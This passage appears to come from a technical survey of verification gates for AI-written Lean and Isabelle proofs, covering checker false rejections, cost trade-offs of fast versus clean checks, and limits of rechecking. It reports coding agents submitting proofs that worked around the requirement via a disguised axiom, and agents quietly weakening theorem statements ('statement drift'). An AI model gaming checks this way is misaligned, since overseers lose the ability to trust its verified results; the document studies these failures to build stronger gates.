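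SafeVerify disagreed on seven of 999 requests, each time rejecting a valid proof. Lean includes a file's name in the internal names of its private helpers. SafeVerify compares two compiled files, so it reported one file's helpers as missing from the other. The seven rejected proofs were 12% of the 58 valid ones. After such a rejection, an agent could spend many revisions looking for a mistake in a correct proof.

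These results are little evidence about deliberately misleading input, because the requests came from clients who wanted valid proofs. If one request in 10,000 were an attempt to deceive the checker, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none about 90% of the time, and a check with no defence against such attempts would look as good as one that stopped them all. If an agent revises until something passes, its submissions are also not a random sample, because each rejection gives it information about what the gate checks for. Xin and colleagues recommend adding a strict checker for hostile or external code.

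They also report a case from FormalQualBench, a benchmark for AI provers. The coding agents Codex and OpenCode both submitted solutions that compiled but worked around the required proof. One of them had introduced an extra axiom in disguise. AXLE's check catches that trick, but the case shows that agents under pressure to pass a gate do produce such workarounds.

### Do session and batch verdicts agree?

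Ren and Li tested whether a warm Isabelle session gives the same verdict as a batch build. They used 93 theories from the HOL-Analysis library as written, and 200 theorems from it in up to four versions each:

- the original proof
- the proof replaced by `sorry`
- the proof without its last closing step
- the proof with the name of a fact changed to one that doesn't exist (197 cases, since three proofs named no facts)

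The session and the build agreed in all 890 checks. Both accepted the 293 intact proofs and theories and rejected the 597 damaged ones. In 13 of the rejected cases, the session reached its time limit instead of finding an error.

The test produced no false acceptances in 597 attempts, so the error rate for this kind of damage is probably below 0.5%. Real mistakes by AI agents are more varied, and the test never changed a statement or added an axiom. Isabelle's batch build doesn't reject new axioms either, so the service has a separate filter that rejects text declaring them. Both methods loaded the same heap, so an error in the heap would have affected them equally. The methods may agree less often on slow proofs, such as the Rocq steps in the liblzma project that timed out only in a cold session.

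### Fast verdicts first, a clean check last

Several systems reuse stored results to give the agent fast verdicts while it revises, then run a clean check at the gate before accepting anything. Ren and Li use session verdicts during a search and a batch build for the final decision. LeanFlow does the same, with LeanProbe for the fast verdicts and an ordinary Lean build for the final decision.

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger system called FormalFlow. Its agents formalised a long proof from quantum complexity theory, producing 126,367 lines of Lean in 63 days. An agent revised its proof until it compiled. The change then had to pass automatic checks and a review against the original paper before it could join the main library. A final audit confirmed that the whole library used only Lean's standard axioms.

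The Lean developers recommend a similar series of increasingly strict checks in *Validating a Lean Proof*, part of The Lean Language Reference. Marks in the editor or a successful build are enough for everyday work. Listing the axioms used reveals gaps in earlier lemmas, and the tool `lean4checker` replays the stored proofs through the kernel. The final check is Comparator with several kernels, which the developers recommend whenever a proof might be malicious. They include unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category, so a gate for AI agents should normally end with this check.

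Suppose an agent makes *k* revisions for each accepted output, a fast check takes time *f* and a clean check takes time *c*. If the clean check runs once, at the end, then

*average cost per revision = f + c/k*

A clean check after every revision would cost *c* each time. The two-level arrangement is cheaper if

*f + c/k < c*, which is the same as *k > c/(c − f)*, provided *f < c*

The table applies this to AXLE's check paired with Comparator, using the average times above, and to a warm Isabelle session paired with a batch build, using median times of 0.41 and 13.6 seconds. The last row uses 63 attempts because one run in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* found its proof on the 63rd.

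| Revisions per accepted output | AXLE, then Comparator | Isabelle session, then batch build |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160.5 s | 14.0 s |
| 5 | 39.5 s | 3.1 s |
| 20 | 16.8 s | 1.1 s |
| 63 | 11.6 s | 0.6 s |
| clean check every time | 151.3 s | 13.6 s |

Both pairs save time from the second revision on. With 20 revisions, the average time falls by a factor of 9 for Lean and 12 for Isabelle. The Lean figures are approximate because Comparator would run only on candidates that had passed the fast check, and those candidates may take more or less time than the average request.

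If the fast check takes 90% as long as the clean one, the arrangement saves time only after ten revisions. If it takes just as long, as it did for zlib's `inflate` module, where the cache saved nothing, the arrangement never saves time. Once *k* exceeds *c/f*, which happens after about 16 revisions for Lean and 33 for Isabelle, the fast checks take more time in total than the clean one. From then on, speeding up the clean check saves less time than speeding up the first check.

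The clean check may also reject an output that the fast one accepted. If this happens with probability *p*, the gate needs an average of 1/(1 − *p*) clean checks per accepted output. Even at 10%, the second term of the formula grows by only 11%, though the agent also has to do more work. A false rejection by the fast check is harder to notice, because the clean check never runs on that output. AXLE and Comparator agreed on 880 rejections, which suggests that false rejections are rare.

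### What a clean check leaves open

The formula spreads the clean check's time over all the revisions, but the author still has to wait for the whole check at the end. With AXLE and Comparator, the fast checks for 20 revisions take about 184 seconds, and the final clean check takes another 151, or 45% of the total. An agent can start its next task during the clean check, but it may have to undo work that relied on a rejected result.

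A clean check doesn't rely on old verdicts for the output, but it often still relies on them for the libraries the output uses. For example, `lean4checker` can save time by assuming that trusted libraries are correct. A clean check with the same checker also repeats any bug in that checker. Even Comparator with several kernels depends on its sandbox being secure and on at least one kernel rejecting any false proof.

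Rechecking a proof cannot show that its statement is the intended one. Lu and colleagues found that agents facing a difficult proof sometimes changed the statement, for example by adding an assumption or weakening the conclusion. They call this *statement drift*. One lemma in the paper required certain operators to be close to a given measurement, but the agents' version allowed a trivial operator on an unrelated space. The proof compiled, and a clean check would have accepted it, but the lemma was useless for the next step of the argument.

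At the end of April, 114 of the project's 283 main declarations still had unsettled statements, proofs or dependencies, although only one theorem contained an explicit `sorry`. When the agents restored the intended statements, the number of `sorry` placeholders rose from one to ten before falling to zero. Of 21,651 review comments and reports, 55% concerned the mathematics and its agreement with the paper. The team wrote automatic checks for some recurring problems, such as theorems that assume their own conclusion, but people still had to review the final definitions.

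Comparator reduces the problem by taking the statement from a separate file that the agent can't change. Someone still has to write that file correctly. Once a person has approved it, the gate can store the approval under a hash of the statement and every definition it uses, just as it stores a verdict. The agent can then revise the proof freely, and the person needs to review again only if the hash changes.
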